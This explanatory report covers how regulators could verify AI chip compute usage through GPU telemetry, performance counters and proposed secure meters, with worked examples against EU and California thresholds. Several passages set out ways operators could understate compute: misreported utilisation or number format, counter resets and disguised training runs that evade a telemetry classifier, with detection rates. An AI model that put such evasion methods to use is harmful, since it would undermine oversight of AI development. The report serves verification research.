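# Measuring AI chip usage: existing performance counters versus dedicated on-chip meters

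## What does it mean to measure how much an AI chip has been used?

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The usual kind in data centres is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA is the main designer. Measuring a chip's use means finding out how much computing it did over some period and, for some purposes, what kind. Data-centre companies routinely do this to bill customers and track down slow programs. Regulators took an interest when governments in Europe and the United States began to introduce requirements for AI models whose training takes more than a specified amount of computation.

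A rule of that kind involves an operator, which owns or runs the chips, and a verifier, which wants a count it can trust. The verifier is an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditor, a treaty partner or sometimes the chip vendor. Their interests can differ because a low count may exempt the operator from a legal duty. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) name two forms of cheating: reporting less computation than a model took, and not reporting a large training run at all.

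A count of an AI chip's usage could come from readings that chips and servers already produce, or from a dedicated secure meter. Today's chips and servers report their own power draw, temperature, clock speed and utilisation, which are together called telemetry. Each chip also has performance counters, hardware registers that count internal events. Engineers built both for debugging and for managing large fleets of machines, and the readings pass through software that the operator controls. A secure meter would be a counter inside the chip that the operator could not reset or alter, and the chip would sign its readings. Researchers have proposed secure meters, but no deployment on AI chips for this purpose is known.

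### Accounting, classification and limiting

Measuring chip use can mean any of three tasks. Accounting means working out how much computing the chips did. Classification means working out whether they were training a new model, running a finished one for customers (inference), or doing something unrelated to AI, such as simulating the weather. Limiting means stopping the chips once they have used up an allowance.

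Cloud providers already hold much of the information that accounting requires. As Erben and colleagues describe, a regulator could use their records to estimate a customer's compute budget, either by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or from data on cluster activity such as the traffic between chips. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of any training run, because the customer may have used some of the compute for other work. Lowering that limit requires classifying the customer's workloads. One crude sign of a large training run is that a customer uses tens of thousands of chips on a high-bandwidth network for a long time. Finer classification would rely on server- or cluster-level activity patterns.

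*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, which limits usage by letting a chip perform operations only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks separately for a current authorisation. If the limit is a number of operations, the limiter needs a meter to detect when the chip has reached it, and any weakness in the meter also weakens the limit. The limiter doesn't need to classify the chip's work as long as the limit covers all kinds of work.

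### Units of use

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's format for fractions. No instrument outside the chip counts operations directly, so most practical methods measure something easier and convert the result into an operation count.

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Invoices record chip-hours, but an idle hour counts as much as a busy one, and an hour on an old chip as much as an hour on a new one. Counting clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces a chip, corrects for a chip running below its rated speed but gives little information about the work done in each tick. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a clock of 1.8 billion ticks a second can perform over half a million operations in one tick, or none. Joules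 measure energy, which an instrument on the power supply can record without touching the chip, but the number of operations per joule depends on the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of between 8.8 and 38.8 times for BitNet, a model design that replaces ordinary multiplications with much simpler binary ones. Bytes moved are the data that pass between a chip and its memory or between chips. Training on many chips involves heavy traffic among them, so bytes moved give some evidence of the kind of work as well as the amount, but two programs that move the same data can do very different amounts of arithmetic.

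Even "operations" is ambiguous, because the hardware usually executes more of them than the model mathematically needs. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. An operator short of memory may discard the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and recompute them during the backward pass. If it recomputes all of them, the hardware executes about eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the mathematics requires. Hardware failures add to the excess, because the operator has to redo any work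 done since the last saved copy of the model. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues.

### From chips and hours to operations

The most common way to estimate operations from the outside is to multiply four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved.

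A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second (close to the figure for NVIDIA's H100 with 16-bit numbers), would have a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation it would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the operator declared a utilisation of 30% and reported everything else truthfully, the same run would be calculated as 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter below its real size.

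Utilisation is the obvious number for an operator to misreport, because it appears mainly in the operator's own logs. An inspector can count the chips, find their peak rate in the vendor's datasheet, and use invoices or power bills to put bounds on the duration. Utilisation also varies widely for legitimate reasons, since parts of a chip spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for training language models. A verifier who knew everything about the example cluster except its utilisation could therefore only estimate that the run used between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. GPUs report a figure called utilisation, but it may not match the fraction of peak arithmetic that the formula requires.

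An operator can also understate usage by declaring the wrong peak rate. The peak roughly doubles when a chip works with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, so an operator that trains in 8-bit but declares the 16-bit peak roughly halves the estimate without altering the utilisation percentage. When a chip runs several formats at once, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak rate of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

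### What the law counts

The main legal thresholds at the end of 2026 apply to training a model, not to chip use in general. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The cluster in the example would reach that total in just under three days. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and has further duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a lower figure of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

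Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine their providers under these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The 10^25 figure may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had called for an update as tens of models were about to pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

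The current US threshold for training compute comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explained in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of its obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

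The European Commission (2025) gives the clearest guidance on how a provider should calculate its number. Its guidelines on general-purpose AI models describe two methods. The hardware-based method uses the formula above. The architecture-based method works from the model's design, and for many language models it reduces to 6 × P × D. Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

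In one of the Commission's worked examples, the result depends heavily on an assumed utilisation. A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s, according to its developer's published description. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 20%, the bottom of the normal range, it would give 2.6 × 10^23. Providers should also make their first estimate before the main training run begins, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, so they can only forecast utilisation at that point.

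The 30% margin is meant to allow for honest uncertainty, but a dishonest provider could also use it to underreport. A provider whose true figure is almost 1.3 × 10^25 could report just under 10^25 and still be within the margin.

A measure of usage also depends on which operations are included. The European Commission includes the computation that a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, even when the provider discards most of the output. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models and the recomputation of activations. The same arithmetic on the same chip may therefore count or not depending on its purpose, so even a perfect hardware counter could not establish how much computation legally counts without some classification of the work. Because Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation, they recommend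 defining training compute without excluding particular techniques.

The Commission's definition excludes recomputation, so if the operator in the example recomputed every activation, 10^26 executed operations would count as 7.5 × 10^25. This is the same figure the operator obtained earlier by lying about utilisation, so a verifier who had only the hardware total could not tell the honest report from the false one.

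Comparing the two methods is a natural but weak check. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison would not reveal an understatement of 25%. The provider also supplies the inputs to both calculations. Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

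### What a trustworthy count needs

A verifier could receive a figure of 7.5 × 10^25 operations for the run that really took 10^26 for several reasons. The figure may be inaccurate because the instruments read 30% utilisation when the truth was 40%. It may be incomplete because they read correctly on only 75,000 of the 100,000 chips. It may lack authenticity, the assurance that it came from the chips at all, because somebody typed it in by hand. It may lack freshness because the operator presented a genuine reading from day 22 on day 29. Or the counter may not have been resistant to reset, and the operator set it back to zero a week into the run.

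Cryptography handles authenticity and freshness well. The basic tool is the digital signature, which uses a pair of matching keys. The chip keeps the private key in protected hardware and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of a report. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the report makes the check fail. The chip's vendor vouches for the public key, so the verifier knows it belongs to a real chip rather than a program imitating one. A valid signature proves who signed the report, but not that the reading in it is correct.

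An operator could resubmit an old signed report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request and accepts only a signed report that contains it. An old report fails this check because it was signed before the verifier chose the number.

Firmware is vendor-supplied software that runs on the chip's own control processors. It may read the counters and assemble the report, so a doctored or outdated version could send false figures under a valid signature. Attestation addresses this risk with a statement of which device, firmware and settings are running, signed with a key held in the hardware. Typically, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware at start-up and signs it together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with those of versions it trusts. Attestation will not reveal an undiscovered flaw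 in a trusted version.

Resisting resets requires a monotonic counter, which is special storage for a number that can only go up, even across resets and power cuts. Completeness depends mostly on people, because messages from the chips that report can't prove that there are no others. Somebody has to keep a register of the chips that exist and find out why one has stopped reporting.

### How hard the operator will try

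How strong the protections on a usage measurement must be depends on who might try to defeat them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes three contexts: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A minimally adversarial operator has little reason to interfere with the count, or too much to lose; a well-known cloud company under a domestic reporting law might be one. A covertly adversarial operator will cheat if it expects to get away with it. An openly adversarial operator does not care who finds out, and may take the chips apart in a laboratory.

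The hardware protection a chip needs depends on whether its operator would cheat covertly or refuse inspections outright. CNAS proposes making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or modify them leaves a permanent mark, as a relatively feasible next step, and judges that this could suffice where inspectors can occasionally visit. Tamper evidence would help deter covert cheating, but it would not help against an operator who never lets inspectors in. In that case, the chip itself has to withstand the attack. Commercial security features typically do not meet that standard, because their designers did not plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Chips can also change hands. Smugglers already move AI chips across borders, and a chip sold to a cooperative customer can end up with a hostile one.

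## What do GPUs already report, and how accurate is it?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already report usage at several levels of detail. Collecting basic signals such as power and temperature adds almost no overhead, while collecting the most detailed counts can make a program run more than ten times slower. A verifier could use some of these readings to estimate the number of operations performed. AMD and Google also supply monitoring tools for their AI chips, but the studies described here all used NVIDIA hardware.

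### Basic signals, fleet metrics and profiling

Programs read an NVIDIA GPU's basic telemetry through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Many engineers use it through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the GPU's driver. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine NVML signals once a second to study disguised training: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host computer. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these signals, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip.

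NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which monitors whole fleets of GPUs, adds metrics based on the chip's performance counters. One is tensor activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply grids of numbers, and they do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. DCGM also reports how busy the memory is and how much data crosses NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the overhead is low enough for continuous monitoring, but the metrics are averages over an interval and do not identify the program or instruction responsible.

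Some GPUs can read only certain groups of counters together. DCGM can measure tensor activity and the activity of the chip's processors at the same time on the T4 but not on the older V100, according to *20250723 nv dcgm* (2025), a programmer's notes on NVIDIA's guide. If a user requests metrics that can't be read together, DCGM switches between them and estimates each one from samples. The estimates should be good for steady work and worse for short bursts. The metrics may also be switched off. In Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs among users, an administrator has to enable them, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*.

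NVML has its own interface for this kind of metric, called GPM. A program takes one sample before a stretch of work and one after, and NVML calculates the metrics for the time between them. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, noted that the samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart. They observed no interference with DCGM or NVIDIA's profilers, and collected four weeks of data from a working system at one sample a minute.

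Profilers give the most detail. They collect counters separately for each kernel, which is a single program that the host computer launches on the GPU, for example to multiply two grids of numbers. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* warns that the slowdown depends heavily on which counters the user selects and how many. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a monitoring system that read 24 counters per kernel with NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute and added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. With that slowdown, the 29-day training run in the earlier example would take from just over one year to more than four. A verifier could profile short samples of a run this way, but not the whole run.

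### What "GPU utilisation" means

The utilisation figure in NVML measures how much of the time the GPU is active, not how much arithmetic it does. NVIDIA defines it in *nvmlUtilization_t* as the percentage of the last sample period in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. A single kernel that runs continuously therefore produces a reading of 100%, however little of the chip it uses.

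The test program in *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) controls a GPU's power draw by running a chain of multiplications and additions on a chosen share of its streaming multiprocessors, the small processors that together make up the chip. At the lowest setting it uses about 1% of them, but by NVIDIA's definition the chip's utilisation would still be 100%. On the A100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU before the H100, 1% is about one of the 108 multiprocessors. The whole chip has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so one multiprocessor can do at most about 0.18 trillion, which is less than a thousandth of the 312 trillion that the chip's tensor cores can do with 16-bit numbers.

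DCGM's metrics would give a better picture of this program. Multiprocessor activity is the share of time in which a multiprocessor has at least one group of threads in progress, averaged over the whole chip. Here it would be about 1%, and tensor activity would be zero. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes a monitoring dashboard that uses multiprocessor activity as its main sign of "real" utilisation. Even that metric can overstate how much arithmetic the chip is doing, because it includes threads that are waiting for data from memory.

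Using NVML's figure for U in the formula C = N × L × H × U would usually give too high an answer. The example cluster achieved 40% of its peak arithmetic, but its GPUs might have had some kernel running almost all the time. With a utilisation of 100%, the formula would give 2.5 × 10^26 operations for a run that took 10^26. NVML's figure can help set an upper limit on the arithmetic, provided the verifier also uses the right peak rate.

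### From tensor activity to a count of operations

Tensor activity is much closer to the quantity that the formula requires. The operations on one chip are approximately:

C = A × f × K × t

A is the average tensor activity, f is the clock rate in cycles per second, K is the number of operations the tensor cores can do in one cycle, and t is the time in seconds. K follows from the vendor's published peak rate. For 16-bit numbers on the A100, dividing 312 trillion operations per second by 1.41 billion cycles per second gives about 221,000 operations per cycle.

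Suppose an A100 runs for one hour at that clock rate with a tensor activity of 40%. It completes about 5.1 × 10^12 clock cycles, and the tensor cores are active in 2.0 × 10^12 of them. At 221,000 operations per active cycle, the chip performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations. A verifier would repeat the calculation for every chip and add up the results.

The answer depends on the number format, which the overall tensor-activity reading does not reveal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list the A100's peak rates for several formats. The same hour, with the same clock and the same 40% activity, gives very different counts:

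| Number format | Peak rate (operations per second) | Operations per cycle | Operations in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 156 trillion | 111,000 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| FP16 or BF16, two 16-bit formats | 312 trillion | 221,000 | 4.5 × 10^17 |
| INT8, 8-bit integers | 624 trillion | 443,000 | 9.0 × 10^17 |

A verifier that did not know the format would be uncertain by a factor of four, compared with a factor of three when it knew everything except utilisation. To narrow the range, it would need a counter that separates the formats or other evidence of which format was used.

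The clock rate is a smaller source of error. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues multiply each activity reading by the published peak rate without adjusting for the clock rate, which overstates the count when the chip runs below its top speed. Kimpson and colleagues recorded A100 clock rates between 1.275 and 1.41 billion cycles a second in one experiment. A chip that spent the whole hour at the lower rate would do about 10% less work than the peak-rate method gives. Adjusting for the average of NVML's clock readings would remove most of this error.

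A complete count would also include arithmetic outside the tensor cores. DCGM has separate activity metrics for ordinary 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, each with its own peak rate, but the 32-bit metric combines floating-point and integer work. The formula also counts every active cycle as if the tensor cores did their full number of operations. It would count useless arithmetic in full, including the grids of zeros that Kimpson and colleagues had the chip multiply in some of their tests.

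### How accurate are the power readings?

Researchers have tested the power sensor more thoroughly than any other part of a GPU's telemetry. Yang and colleagues examined more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations, up to Hopper, which includes the H100. They ran a program that switched the chip between high and low power in a regular pattern, and worked out from the readings when the sensor was measuring. For the GPUs they could physically reach, they also measured power 5,000 times a second with a separate meter between the power supply and the card.

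In tests, the A100 updated its power reading every 100 milliseconds but measured for only 25 of them, so power drawn during the other 75 did not affect the reading. When the same short kernel ran four times in a row on an A100, nvidia-smi reported power draws ranging from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's "instant" power reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over the last second. On the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a conventional processor, the sensor covers only 20 milliseconds in every 100, and the "instant" GPU power reading also includes the conventional processor's power.

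The gap can cause large errors for short programs. Yang and colleagues measured the energy use of nine programs, including image recognition and a language model, by running each once and using nvidia-smi's readings as reported. The results were off by 39% on average. They then repeated each program many times, added short delays so that different parts fell within the measuring window, and discarded the first readings. This reduced the average error to about 5%.

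The remaining error comes mainly from a small resistor on the circuit board. The sensor calculates the current from the voltage across the resistor, so a resistor slightly above or below its nominal value makes every reading too high or too low by the same percentage. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that plus or minus 5% fit better, which is 35 watts for an H100 drawing 700 watts.

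The sampling gap should matter much less for a training run that lasts weeks. The sensor takes ten measurements a second, so it covers every phase of the work many times unless the work repeats in step with the sensor. Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to control when the measuring window starts. The resistor error does not shrink over time, but it varies from card to card and may partly cancel out across thousands of cards. A verifier with physical access could get more accurate readings by calibrating each card against an external meter, because reported power rose almost perfectly linearly with true power on a single card.

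Driver updates can also change what a power reading measures. On most Ampere GPUs (though not the A100), the standard power reading was an average over one second until March 2023. The next driver version changed it to an average over 100 milliseconds, and later drivers returned to one second. A verifier comparing logs from different months would need to know which driver each machine was running.

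### The energy counter and impossible readings

GPUs also have an energy counter, which adds up the joules the chip has used. A running total would be more convenient for accounting than a series of power readings, but Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy specification for the A100's counter. The documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% only for power readings on two much older generations, Fermi and Kepler. Kimpson and colleagues used that figure as a working assumption. Their measurements of energy per operation agreed to within 2–3% across three A100s. This is evidence that the counter is consistent, but all three cards could share the same bias.

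The energy counter may be accurate, but without a published specification a regulator can't tell how large a discrepancy would suggest cheating. The counter also resets to zero whenever someone reloads the GPU's driver, so it isn't monotonic, as a trustworthy count requires.

There is less evidence on how often the activity metrics are wrong. Cankur and colleagues searched a month of records from a large supercomputer for physically impossible values, such as utilisation above 100%, and found them in fewer than one record in a million. They suspected overflow, in which a counter passes the largest number it can store and wraps round. The result suggests that gross faults are rare, but the check could not detect a reading of 60% when the true value was 40%. Finding errors of that kind would require running programs with a known number of operations.

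### What the counters reveal about honest users

Cankur and colleagues analysed 75,703 jobs from March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US Department of Energy's computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its GPU section has 7,168 A100s, and the data include a DCGM reading from each one every ten seconds. The users were mostly scientists with no known reason to deceive anyone about their chip use, so the data show how untidy readings can be even without deception.

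Many jobs left most of their chips idle. Average utilisation was highest, at 47–48%, for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs, and typical utilisation fell to about 20% for larger jobs. These figures use the generous definition, which counts any running kernel. Of the jobs with four GPUs, 12% never used three of them, because Perlmutter allocates GPUs in blocks of four even to users who need only one. Chip-hours would overstate those jobs' GPU use at least fourfold. A verifier that treated low utilisation as a sign of concealment would also suspect many innocent users.

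The researchers estimated how much arithmetic each job did per byte moved to or from memory. By this measure, 81% of the jobs were memory-bound, meaning the supply of data limited their speed more than the chip's arithmetic speed did. Memory-bound jobs that kept the memory busy more than 40% of the time had high utilisation even when they did little 64-bit arithmetic, the most common kind on Perlmutter. They also tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with the same number of GPU-hours, so a higher energy reading did not necessarily mean more operations.

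Across all jobs, utilisation correlated fairly strongly with power draw (0.78) and multiprocessor activity (0.76), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its correlation with 64-bit arithmetic was only about 0.5, for both memory-bound and compute-bound jobs. Utilisation is therefore a fair guide to whether a chip is busy, but a poor guide to how many operations it performs.

Perlmutter's workload is unlike an AI company's. About 44% of the jobs used only 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in scientific simulation and rare in AI, and 6% relied on the tensor cores alone. The percentages would probably be very different in a cluster built to train language models, although the problems of interpretation would be similar.

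The study also shows how much a count depends on the operator's other records. DCGM's readings do not include the name of the job that was running, so Cankur and colleagues had to match the time and location of each reading with the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. A verifier who wanted the total for one training run would need the same logs and would have to trust them. The researchers also left out jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs from staff accounts, and jobs with an average utilisation below 1%. Those exclusions make sense for research, but if a verifier copied them, an operator could easily hide work in the excluded jobs.

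### The case for starting with existing counters

Despite these weaknesses, existing counters have a large practical advantage over secure meters because they are already in the chips. A regulator could ask for readings from today's clusters without waiting for new hardware. The readings also amount to little data for a large cluster. Sampling nine NVML signals once a second on each of 100,000 GPUs produces about 78 billion numbers a day, or roughly 300 gigabytes at four bytes each.

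Another argument for NVML is privacy. An AI company is unlikely to let an outsider inspect its model or training data, and Rahman and Tajdari stress that NVML's signals give access to neither. Such signals can still leak information about a model. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that used a program sharing a GPU with a model to infer the model's architecture from power and energy readings available to software. Readings taken once a second should reveal less than the rapid measurements such attacks can use, but an operator may reasonably want to limit how often the verifier takes them.

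Existing counters could also be the basis for an open measurement standard. Under one proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from their AI jobs, with labels for training, inference and non-AI work. Researchers could use this archive to compare chips, test methods of converting readings into operations, and agree on what each reading means. They could later add external meters and signed readings. Public projects that train open models are suitable sources because they have large clusters and can provide the labels. AI companies have the largest clusters but are unlikely to publish the labels, and independent researchers can label their own jobs but rarely have access to thousands of chips.

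One candidate is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 GH200 chips, on which researchers trained an open language model called Apertus. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the GH200's power sensor had the longest gaps of any chip's, so Alps would need external meters to calibrate its readings. Permission to publish data may be harder to get at other sites. Cankur and colleagues released their analysis code, but Department of Energy rules prevented them from sharing the Perlmutter data.

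A voluntary archive would mostly attract operators whom nobody suspects. A company might cite its participation as a reason to avoid inspections, although its own software could alter or withhold the readings before anyone else saw them. The archive would be more useful for calibration than for enforcement, since a verifier must know the range of honest readings before it can recognise an abnormal one.

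## Can telemetry reveal training that the operator disguises?

In small-scale tests, basic telemetry has revealed most disguised training, though some disguises escaped detection more than half the time. The main evidence is a study of NVML readings that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 and presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their results depend on the operator being unable to alter the readings.

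Earlier studies mostly dealt with honest users. As Rahman and Tajdari recount, Tang and colleagues (2022) and Weakley and colleagues (2025) distinguished machine learning from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it. Gangwal and colleagues (2019) studied a problem closer to hidden training, using performance counters to look for covert cryptocurrency mining. They predicted that miners could avoid detection by limiting their mining, though this would reduce their profit.

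Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud customer who rents GPUs and controls only the programs that run on them. The cloud provider controls the host machine and takes the readings, so it could use this kind of classifier without new hardware. The second evader is an operator that owns the chips and controls all the software the readings pass through.

### How the classifier works

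Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. The runs comprised 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Together they took about 117 GPU-hours. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

They divided the recordings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power draw, how regularly it rises and falls, and how quickly the memory fills up. They then classified each window with a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics to classify the window, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the chip was training.

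For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the classification into two stages. One forest separates machine learning from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest uses changes in the signals over time rather than the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. An operator therefore can't defeat it simply by keeping the chip's average power at a level typical of inference.

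A separate test on an H100 showed why patterns over time matter. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic the chip did per byte of data moved in 286 configurations of non-training work. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill, the stage of inference in which a language model reads its prompt, could have almost exactly the same ratio as training.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly, and shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4%. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU model often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

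### Five rounds of disguise and detection

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the new examples. They tested 20 families of disguise. In the fifth round, the evader could inspect the classifier's internal workings (a white-box attack).

The results depend heavily on how Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier. For the 98.2% figure, they never put the same run in both the training and test data, but the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguise. Its detection rate was 100% for disguises in its training data. A real operator might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen, so Rahman and Tajdari also used leave-one-strategy-out testing. They trained the classifier on all but one of the 20 families of disguise, tested it on the remaining family, and repeated this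 for each family.

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several techniques | 83–100% | 98–100% |
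| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate for unseen disguises was 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. These averages weight every family equally, but an operator would choose the disguise most likely to work. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. The lowest was 43%, for a white-box disguise based on a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The most successful family that didn't rely on inside knowledge escaped detection about 41% of the time.

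Even leave-one-strategy-out testing may overstate how well a verifier would do, because the classifier can learn from related disguises invented in the same round. Against a completely new kind of disguise, a verifier would perform more like the previous round's classifier, which missed up to 94% of the training in round five. A verifier could reduce this disadvantage by keeping its readings and rechecking them each time the classifier improves. NVML readings take up little space, so it could store and recheck months of records.

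Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in all four families, on machines with up to eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari think this is because the GPUs must exchange data in characteristic patterns, including over NVLink. However, none of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could detect NVLink exchanges only through their effects on signals such as power and utilisation. The multi-GPU disguises came from round four, before the evader had access to the classifier's internal workings, so the 99.6% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a white-box attack on several GPUs.

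### False alarms

The classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. If a verifier checked 10,000 chips once while none were training, it would flag about 306 of them. Checking each chip every 30 seconds would produce about 880,000 false flags a day.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips were secretly training, one check at the classifier's overall detection rate of 98.9% would flag about 99 of them, along with 303 chips that were not training. About one flag in four would be correct. If the operator used the disguise with a 43% detection rate, about one flag in eight would be correct.

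The verifier can trade false alarms against missed training by changing the probability threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider might set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. They give the 3.06% rate for only one threshold, so it is unclear how a different one would affect false alarms and missed training.

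Combining evidence over time could help much more. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. At a 3.06% false-positive rate, a chip with no hidden training would be flagged in about four of them, while a chip whose hidden training has a 43% chance of detection in each window would be flagged in about 52. A verifier that investigated only chips with at least 20 flagged windows would almost always catch the hidden training and almost never investigate a chip without it.

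That calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which is unlikely. Chips often run the same program for hours, and a program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next. Missed detections may persist too. The 43% figure is an average over three variants of the disguise, so the classifier may catch one variant almost every time and another hardly ever. Watching for longer would do little to expose a variant that the classifier consistently misses.

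In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored a single H200 with an external current probe instead of NVML. To combine evidence, the monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

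The true false-alarm rate could be considerably higher or lower. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent only 28 minutes on inference. There were no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. A verifier would need much longer recordings from busy chips to estimate how many inspectors it needed.

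### Would more detailed counters help?

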